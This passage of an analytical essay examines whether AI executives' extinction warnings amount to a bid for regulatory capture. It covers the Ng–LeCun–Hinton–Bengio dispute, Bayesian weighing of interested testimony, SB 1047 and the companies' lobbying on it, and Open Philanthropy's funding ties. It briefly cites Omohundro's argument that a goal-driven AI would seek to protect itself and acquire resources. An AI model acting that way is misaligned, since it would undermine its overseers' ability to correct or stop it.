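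Ng and LeCun disagreed about the executives' honesty. VentureBeat reported Ng's view that the companies were "lying" about some risks. LeCun said that he hadn't used the word, and that he thought some of the leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong. This matters for the charge of capture because Carpenter and Moss's standard requires proof of intent, and an executive who wants strict rules out of real fear may not intend to serve the industry. LeCun's version is closer to Yandle's coalition, in which sincere Baptists help the bootleggers. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, similarly said in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* that people who warn of doom might be unintentionally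 aiding big companies.

Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture, but this is weak evidence because an executive who was seeking it would have denied it too. He also told CNBC that he worried about three kinds of risk: present harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the difficulty of controlling future systems as capable as people. The risk of misuse could justify limits on open-weight models, since he described it partly as a question of who has access to AI systems. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't address LeCun's claim that such limits would leave a few companies in control.

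In his reply to Ng, Hinton wrote that he had left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the danger, and that this did not fit the theory of a conspiracy by big technology companies. He later qualified this account in an interview with Zhao (2025), saying that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had only timed his departure so that he could talk to a reporter. He had not hidden this, since Brown reported in 2023 that he gave his age as part of his reason for leaving. Hinton therefore gave up less than his reply suggested. But Google no longer employed him when he signed the statement, and he had no obvious reason to help it keep out competitors.

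Bengio replied to LeCun that nobody knew whether AI would be safe, and that it was dangerous to call it safe without strong evidence. But he agreed with part of the critics' case. In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), he called the concentration of power "the number two problem" after extinction and advised governments to listen to independent voices as well as technology companies. Someone who holds both views would want rules on dangerous systems that do not hand the market to a few firms. Wanting such rules is not a sign of bad faith, though they may be hard to achieve.

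The accusers also had commercial interests. Meta was one of the largest developers of open-weight models and stood to lose from the rules LeCun opposed. Fortune (2023) reported that by December, Meta and IBM were promoting open models in Washington while Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pressed for a different kind of regulation. Anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because of commercial interest has to discount LeCun's reassurances for the same reason.

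### Warnings from before there was a product

The warnings began decades before the companies' AI products, which suggests that executives did not invent the danger to protect those products. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly until it far surpassed people. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources, since both would help it reach the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these ideas in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

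Researchers were also discussing policy before the commercial boom. In a paper whose first version dates from 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) considered what governments should aim for if machines came to surpass human intelligence. Allan Dafoe signed the 2023 statement as a governance lead at Google DeepMind, so his concern predated his job at an AI company.

Altman's record on AI risk starts in 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Machine intelligence, part 2* called on the US government and all others to regulate its development, though Altman thought it was probably still decades away. VentureBeat noted at the time that he generally considered technology over-regulated and was making an exception.

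These posts show that Altman did not make up the danger in 2023 to protect ChatGPT, but they do not show that his later proposals were disinterested. A person can sincerely hold a belief for years, then find it useful and choose which rules to ask for accordingly. There is a hint of this in the 2015 post, where Altman wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". By the end of that year he had co-founded a laboratory whose founders certainly counted themselves among the good guys. The early date also has no bearing on whether the belief is true, since people can be wrong for a long time.

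A late warning isn't a sign of bad motives either. Bengio said in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that he knew some of the arguments about AI safety but didn't take them seriously until he saw from ChatGPT how fast the field was moving. Judged only by its date, his warning would look more suspicious than Altman's, although Bengio had no chatbot to protect. ChatGPT gave companies something to protect, but it was also new evidence, which is a good reason to change one's mind.

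### The complaint from AI ethics researchers

Researchers who study the harms of existing AI, such as biased decisions and privacy violations, had a different complaint. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal and chief adviser to the AI Now Institute, called belief in extinction risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that large technology companies were using to promote their products. Timnit Gebru questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers, and saw the warnings as a diversion. In the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, objected to the substance of the warnings and said that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis".

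*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways that talk of extinction might help a company. Such talk makes the technology sound powerful, attracts investors, helps with recruitment because the work seems important, and gives executives a leading part in policy discussions. It can also let a company appear to call for regulation while avoiding rules on its present products and awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. The paper presents these benefits as fact, but elsewhere it lists whether companies benefit from such talk among the questions on which people disagree. It offers no measurements of any of the benefits.

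Ng and the ethics researchers agreed that companies profited from fear, but Ng feared this would lead to too much regulation, while the ethics researchers feared too little regulation of products already on sale. Both could happen if a law were strict on future or open models and lenient on current ones. OpenAI's 2023 plan exempted existing systems, so the ethics researchers had some reason for their suspicion. But it also exempted open-source projects below the threshold, which fits Ng's account less well.

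### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Swoboda and colleagues set out the complaint as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction risk has four effects:

- more hype about AI and more investment in it;
- technology executives who dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation;
- companies that steer public discussion towards future risks;
- politicians who write laws for future AI instead of the AI people already use.

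The second premise is that these effects, if real, draw attention away from the harms AI is causing now. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both. More investment also does not necessarily distract from present harms, because some of it can pay for work on them.

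They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but attribute this to the power and wealth that executives already had. Executives in other industries have been as prominent and have usually played down the risks of their products, as in tobacco and energy. A push for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but it is common in profit-making industries and does not depend on extinction risk.

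The evidence on the third effect is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, who called an image generator's errors "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the tool offline. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. The first example shows that a company will address a present harm once it has become a scandal, and the second is an allegation. Neither rules out that these companies prefer to talk about the future when they can. Swoboda and colleagues argue more convincingly that frightening people would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because a frightened public may demand more of it immediately.

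On the fourth effect, they point to California's laws against deepfakes and to an order by President Joe Biden that covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor also vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. In these cases, politicians did not neglect current problems for the sake of future ones.

The second premise is not much stronger, since concern about one danger can increase concern about others. Swoboda and colleagues cite 2023 research that found internet search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that ethics organizations were still receiving funding. They describe part of this evidence as only suggestive, and search data can't show how much attention present harms would otherwise have received. They also concede that priorities can compete to some extent. For example, a developer worried about bias might focus on cleaning training data, which might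 do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, and this is a reason to check the paper's reasoning. That reasoning is strongest where it distinguishes correlation from causation.

Bengio has said that people asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it took up all the public's attention. In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he replied that nobody asks climate campaigners to stay silent for the sake of child labour victims. He thought people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones should be allies, since both want public oversight and the technology lobby has weakened laws that would provide it.

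### From profit to falsehood

The warning could be true even if every accusation about motive were correct. Arguing that a claim must be false because people profit from it is a fallacy called circumstantial ad hominem. But ignoring the speaker's interest is also a mistake, and probability theory shows how much difference that interest should make.

Let *H* be the claim that the danger is serious and *W* the fact that a particular person has warned of it. By Bayes' rule, a listener should revise the odds of *H* like this:

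*odds after the warning = odds before × P(W | H) / P(W | not H)*

The fraction is the probability that the person would give the warning if the danger is serious, divided by the probability that they would give it if the danger is not serious. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener is at first 10 per cent confident that the danger is serious. A professor with nothing to gain would be 60 per cent likely to warn if the danger were serious and 15 per cent likely if it were not. The fraction is 4, so the listener's confidence should rise to about 31 per cent. An executive who profits from alarm might be 90 per cent likely to warn if the danger were serious and 75 per cent likely if it were not. The fraction is 1.2, so the listener's confidence should rise only to about 12 per cent.

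If the executive would have given the warning whatever the facts, the fraction is 1 and the listener should stay at 10 per cent. An interest can therefore remove all of a warning's weight as evidence, but it gives the listener no new reason to think the danger isn't real.

The one exception would be if a company that knew its product was deadly would keep quiet for fear of a ban, while one that knew its product was harmless would advertise it as dangerously powerful. A warning would then be evidence of safety. The claim that talk of extinction is mere publicity counts against the danger itself only if something like this is true. But the executives would then have to know privately that there is nothing to fear, and even LeCun thought that some of them were sincere.

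Evidence from people without the interest can make up for the weakness of an executive's warning. In the example, a second professor who had reached the same view independently would multiply the odds by 4 again and raise the listener's confidence to 64 per cent, but one who was only repeating the first would add nothing. The statement's hundreds of signatories fall between these two cases, because many had read the same books and knew one another. Hinton and Bengio at least did not need to rely on a company's account of the technology, since they had done much of the research behind it.

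Bengio also cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. He trusts such figures only to some extent, much like economists' long-range forecasts, and doesn't think they are enough to decide policy by themselves. Many AI researchers work in industry, so the survey is not wholly free of the commercial interest at issue.

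Arguments that anyone can check are less exposed to this problem. Whether Omohundro's reasoning about self-preservation is sound does not depend on who repeats it, and a critic can attack it by showing that real AI systems do not try to preserve themselves. The speaker's interest matters most when listeners must take a claim on trust, as when a company reports tests that nobody outside it has repeated.

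### What the warning cost the companies

People rarely say things that damage themselves unless they believe them, and American courts sometimes admit second-hand testimony for that reason. An executive who tells the public that the company's line of work might kill everyone seems to be making such a statement, since it could alarm customers, invite regulation and be quoted in a lawsuit after an accident. Before 2023 it may also have harmed the executive socially. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, described the 2023 extinction statement as a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said that more people held such fears than the AI community supposed.

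But the extinction statement was easy for industry leaders to sign, because it concerned AI in general, committed nobody to anything and could even make a company's products sound more impressive. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Altman criticized it for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. Many of the industry leaders who had not signed that letter signed the May statement, which, as Fortune (2023) observed, had even less detail but did not mention a pause.

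The same thing happened in October 2025, when another open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind among its signatories, but none of those companies' leaders. Peng Zhang of the Chinese company z.AI was the only chief executive to sign among the eight developers it checked. Amodei did sign a 2026 statement by AI company employees, but its signatories asked the US government only to help build the means of slowing development in case this became necessary.

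The leaders of the three laboratories have been more willing to sign a warning than a demand to stop. A company that wanted to benefit from alarm without slowing its own work would do this, but so would someone who feared extinction and thought a pause would only let less careful developers take the lead. The leaders' signatures on the 2023 statement are weak evidence about the danger, so the case for taking it seriously has to rest on the arguments and on the views of people with less to gain.

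## California's SB 1047 and where the companies stood

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. One of its three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sister organization of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement. The bill was the first serious American test of whether the companies whose leaders had signed that statement would back a binding law.

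### Duties, liability and thresholds

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dealt with "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model committing what would be a crime if a person did it; and anything comparably grave. A developer had duties at each stage of a model's life:

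- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a protocol describing its tests and safeguards.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
- From 2026 it had to pay for an independent audit every year. It also had to send the state's Attorney General an annual statement of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

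The bill did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, so it was lighter than the licensing Altman had proposed to the US Senate. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. Courts could also award damages and order a company to stop. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with other developers' protocols for similar models.

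The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took over responsibility for the result if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP costing more than $10 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for coverage.

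From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation. The dollar threshold largely answers Ball's objection that a fixed compute threshold catches smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved, a model that had cost $100 million to train would cost $50 million, and the law would no longer cover it.

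### The developers that opposed it

OpenAI came out against the bill in August, a week before the final votes. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that frontier models raise questions of national security, which federal agencies are better equipped to handle. It also warned that the law would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and a state board but not to any of the duties on developers.

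Altman had also asked for federal regulation in 2023, so OpenAI was consistent on that point. But Congress had passed no such law, and the three federal bills OpenAI endorsed in its letter concerned a government safety institute, research computing and education. None would have replaced the duties in SB 1047.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required. Developers could choose their own tests, but the June version required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It is hard to know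 what would count as assurance without an agreed way to measure the risk.

A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral on SB 1047 but preferred a national law (*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024). Lovely also noted that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill.

### Anthropic's two letters

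On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it requested, and said it might or might not do so if the legislature made only some of them.

Anthropic's main request was to replace prevention with deterrence. Companies would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about following it, but the state would not judge its contents. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, and that regulators might enforce the wrong ones. It had found many ambiguities in its own policy when first applying it to a product.

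Wiener amended the bill in August. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reports that he said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. The final text gave Anthropic part of what it had asked for in its July letter.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the legislature did |
|---|---|
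| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state regulator | Abolished it, but let another agency set binding rules for audits |
| Allow enforcement before any harm only over missing protocols, false statements or imminent danger | Limited the main penalties to harm or imminent danger, but allowed earlier court orders |
| Make the quality of a company's protocol count in judging reasonable care | Agreed |
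| Remove references to perjury | Agreed |
| Remove a rule that developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices | Agreed |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Added the $10 million minimum |
| Let the state raise the compute threshold but not lower it | Let the state move it either way |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept them |
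| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the 72-hour limit |
| Exclude contractors from whistleblower protection | Kept them in |

On 21 August, the date of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". It judged that companies like itself could manage the burden and listed its remaining concerns, and it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

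Anthropic opposed the bill in July 2024 and leaned in favour of the amended version in August, but never endorsed it. Later accounts have overstated both its opposition and its support. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic "publicly opposed" the bill, which is true only of the July version. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company had announced its support, which goes further than the August letter. Anthropic later became more critical of SB 1047. When it backed the lighter SB 53 in 2025, it complained of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates", although in August 2024 it had called the required protocols flexible and said that their details were up to the companies.

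### The bill's supporters inside the industry

Elon Musk was the main exception among the heads of large developers. He said publicly that California should probably pass the bill, and he had also signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training. His support may have been self-interested, since he was a critic of OpenAI and owned xAI, which was building competing models, but the bill would have bound xAI too once its models were large enough.

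Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter* reports that employees of the three companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year and accused it of recklessness, told The Markup that companies could not be trusted to follow their own procedures when money and power were at stake. These endorsements are better evidence of sincere concern than signatures on the 2023 extinction statement, because employees who backed SB 1047 supported a law that their employers were trying to stop, while those who signed the statement often joined their own chief executive.

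### Would the bill have entrenched large firms?

The most determined opposition came from investors and start-ups. Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned in a letter that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". They also claimed that developers might go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The June version made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's testing, but an honest failure to predict misuse would not have been perjury. The August amendments removed the criminal penalty.

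Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), also known as a16z, set out the argument about competition in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. It had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. The firm wrote that big technology companies have "armies of lawyers", while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. It also gave reasons why the thresholds would not protect start-ups, which can be checked against the bill:

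- Many AI start-ups had raised more than $100 million. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to a company's funding, and a start-up that raises $100 million rarely spends all of it on one training run.
- Three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and more would soon follow. But 3 × 10²⁵ was the threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. The firm compared it with the computing power used to train models from scratch, for which the threshold was 10²⁶. The three models also belonged to Google, Meta and OpenAI.
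- Anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But the main duties applied to a "developer", and the June version already limited that term to those who trained or fine-tuned a model above a threshold.

The firm correctly said that the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost, and the legislature added one the same month. The firm also had a point about the shutdown requirement, because the June version could be read to cover copies of a model that other people had downloaded, which no developer can switch off. The final text covered only models the developer controlled.

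The law would still have covered some start-ups, since a new company can raise enough money to train a model at that scale. Anthropic was only three years old. But Lovely asked why a company rich enough to train a model of unprecedented size could not afford basic safety tests. The direct costs of compliance would have been small compared with a $100 million training run.

The argument about open-weight models is stronger because it holds even if the bill does not cover start-ups. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that many start-ups build on these models because they cannot afford to train their own. If fear of liability had stopped Meta from releasing its next large model, these start-ups would have lost a source of free models and might have had to buy access from OpenAI or Google. Mozilla (2024) raised concerns about open source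 in a joint letter with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, two organizations that publish open models and tools. The AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta, predicted that the bill would increase reliance on proprietary systems.

The Assembly committee supported the bill but found a reason to take this concern seriously. The bill held the original developer responsible for versions that others had fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of words), while a leaked estimate put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after the far larger amount of fine-tuning the bill covered. The final bill required reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance,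 which reduced the problem for open-weight developers but did not remove it.

How much this would have helped the closed developers depends on what other models start-ups could have used. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted in The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open-weight models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Start-ups could then have used the foreign models. Chinese open-weight models have since taken the lead even without the bill.

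The claim that SB 1047 would have entrenched large firms is also hard to reconcile with the claim that those firms warn of catastrophe to get such laws. OpenAI and Google sold closed models and would have gained most if open ones had become scarcer, yet both opposed the bill. Either they expected little protection from it, or they thought the protection was not worth the burdens the bill would impose on them. This weakens the simple form of the charge, but a company may still have wanted a different law, such as a federal licence that it had helped to design. Because SB 1047 spared most small firms, a company could oppose it and still want a rule that covered them.

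### Whom Anthropic's amendments served

Anthropic did more than any other large developer to shape the bill, so the question of self-interest applies to it most directly. Its most suspicious request was to remove a rule that would have required developers and cloud companies to charge according to published, uniform schedules and barred them from anticompetitive pricing. The rule could have benefited smaller companies that buy computing power or access to models. Anthropic called the rule unrelated to catastrophic risk, which was fair, and said it might have unintended effects on the market. But Anthropic sold access to models, and its investors Amazon and Google were two of the largest cloud companies. The legislature dropped the rule.

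The new test of reasonable care might also have suited Anthropic. It had published the first safety policy of this kind, and a court would have compared other companies' protocols with those of their peers. A company with a well-developed protocol has less to fear from such a test than one with a hasty one or none. But the companies the test would have hurt were other large developers, and OpenAI and Google had similar policies.

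Most of the other requests do not look like an attempt to raise rivals' costs, because they would have lowered the cost of compliance for every covered developer, including the richest. Anthropic also asked for a minimum cost for fine-tuning to be covered and for a threshold that could only rise. Both would have kept the law from applying to small firms, which a company seeking an entry barrier would not want.

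The more plausible complaint is that Anthropic weakened a safety law. Lovely quoted a researcher at a top AI company whose safety colleagues were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter", and cited a Vox report that safety groups had expected Anthropic to welcome more oversight. Deterrence through liability is weaker when the harm is a catastrophe, because a company may not have enough money to pay for mass casualties, and money would not undo them. But rules that prescribe untested methods can waste effort or lock in bad practice, and Anthropic was willing to accept liability for disasters its models helped cause. Whether its changes served the public depends on which of these problems is worse, and people with no stake in the company could disagree about that. The changes did not win over the industry. Two days after Anthropic's August letter, CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, and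 its allies wrote that the amendments failed to address most of their core concerns.

### The veto

SB 1047, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of actual risk. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would hold large models to strict standards even for basic functions, regardless of where they were used or whether they handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

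Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill were not the main arguments of its opponents in the industry. He did not say that it would entrench large firms. His complaint that it covered only the largest models conflicts with that argument, because a law that reached small but dangerous models would burden the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz claimed to be defending. He also disliked the $100 million minimum that protected those start-ups. He rejected the view that California should leave the matter to Washington, writing that a state approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

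OpenAI, Google and Meta got the result they wanted, which makes the veto a possible case of corrosive capture. But Newsom's veto message is poor evidence that they caused it. He had already warned against overregulation in May, before Meta and OpenAI sent their letters, and a governor who had yielded to lobbying would hardly have said so in the message. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Newsom responded to the bill's defeat by convening academics and other experts, and Wiener drew on their advice for SB 53 the following year.

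## Money behind the warnings and against them

The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization co-sponsored SB 1047, has no AI model to sell, so critics who saw its campaigns as part of a bid for regulatory capture looked at its donors. In late 2022 it received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy was closely aligned with effective altruism and got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic.

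### The fellows in Congress

These links became a political issue in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before with nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote that Horizon aimed to close the gap between policy and new technology by placing fellows for one or two years.

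Some of the fellows worked for the senators who were writing AI law. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate majority leader's work on AI, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had just published a licensing framework with Josh Hawley, had one who came straight from OpenAI. His spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

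Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not work on issues where their funders have specific policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit those funders. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

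Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the organization had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 only partly supports the claim about screening. In it, the organization said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

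Critics have sometimes made the fellowships sound more secret than they were. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", but Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's public website. A better example of secrecy is an email from April 2023 in which Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation think tank, attached a detailed plan for licensing AI, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. That month, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risk. RAND said that Alstott's plan was not yet final and that its rules prevented any funder from influencing its conclusions.

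Other organizations also pay for congressional staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science funds fellows, and a second Politico report from 2023 found that Google and Microsoft were helping fund key staffers in the AI debate. Supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy agree that it gained influence largely because Congress employs so few people who understand AI.

### Grants, shares and friendships

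The fellowships were a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI and related subjects. Politico also reported these grants:

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million |
| The same centre | 2021 | $42 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million |
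| RAND, for AI risk | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
| RAND, for biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million |

Excluding the OpenAI grant, these total about $118 million. Levine said that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no equity, and that many of the groups Open Philanthropy funded did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

Unlike a grant, an investment gives the funder a commercial interest. In 2021 Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic. He told Politico that any returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". Keeping this promise would reduce his conflict of interest, since he would not profit personally, but would not remove it. His philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well, and people who believe their grants prevent disasters may want that money as much as investors want a profit.

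Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's best-known donors, also acquired a large stake in Anthropic through his companies. After the companies collapsed, their bankruptcy managers sold the stake to repay creditors.

Anthropic no longer depends on donors like these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total the company has raised at $141 billion, more than a thousand times the size of the 2021 round. Early investors usually get a larger share of a company for each dollar, so Moskovitz's stake may have become very valuable, but most of Anthropic's funding now comes from investors with ordinary commercial motives.

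Politico also described personal ties. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members, though Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been Dario Amodei's roommate. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, could spend its two grants at his discretion. In September 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally has the power to elect a majority of the board.

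Moskovitz also had ties to OpenAI. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, which shared a board member with OpenAI. Because people tend to trust and help those they know, friendships and shared boards are good reasons to ask for disclosure, but they don't show that anyone asked for a favour.

### Did the network act as one?

From 2025, Sacks and other critics described the funders, the non-profits and Anthropic as a single network. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* revived the complaint about Horizon and discussed it alongside export controls on advanced chips, which effective altruists tend to support. But many national security hawks support these controls too, because they want to limit China's military use of AI.

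The funded groups disagreed with Anthropic about licensing, which is evidence against the claim that they were working for it. Matheny recommended licensing to Congress, Alstott drafted a plan for it, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose research Open Philanthropy had funded, argued for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

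SB 1047 was another point of disagreement. The Center for AI Safety's sister organization sponsored the bill, and Anthropic helped to weaken it. It is hard to see why Anthropic would have done so if it secretly favoured the bill, though a company might oppose a rule in public while its allies quietly promote it.

The influence may also have run from the companies to the funders. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has complained that many effective altruist institutions will not fund public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence with AI companies. If she is right, these ties made the movement's demands milder, which would be closer to corrosive capture than to a plan to burden start-ups.

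### Commercial interest and conviction

Much of the 2023 criticism was about Open Philanthropy's beliefs. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that the organization was drawing Congress's attention away from the harms of existing AI. A funder could do that out of sincere belief, without profiting from it.

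Both also made the commercial argument that licensing would favour the leading companies. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, who would be exempt. Altman defended his licensing plan in the same way, and both defences are weak when applied to start-ups that hope to challenge the leaders.

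The term "regulatory capture" properly applies only to the commercial side of the accusation. Carpenter and Moss define capture by the intent and action of the regulated industry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) similarly requires both industry influence and a result that harms the public interest. A foundation that persuades officials to share its beliefs has not captured them for an industry. People may still object that billionaires' beliefs have too much weight in politics, but that objection would apply even if the beliefs were true and the donors owned no shares.

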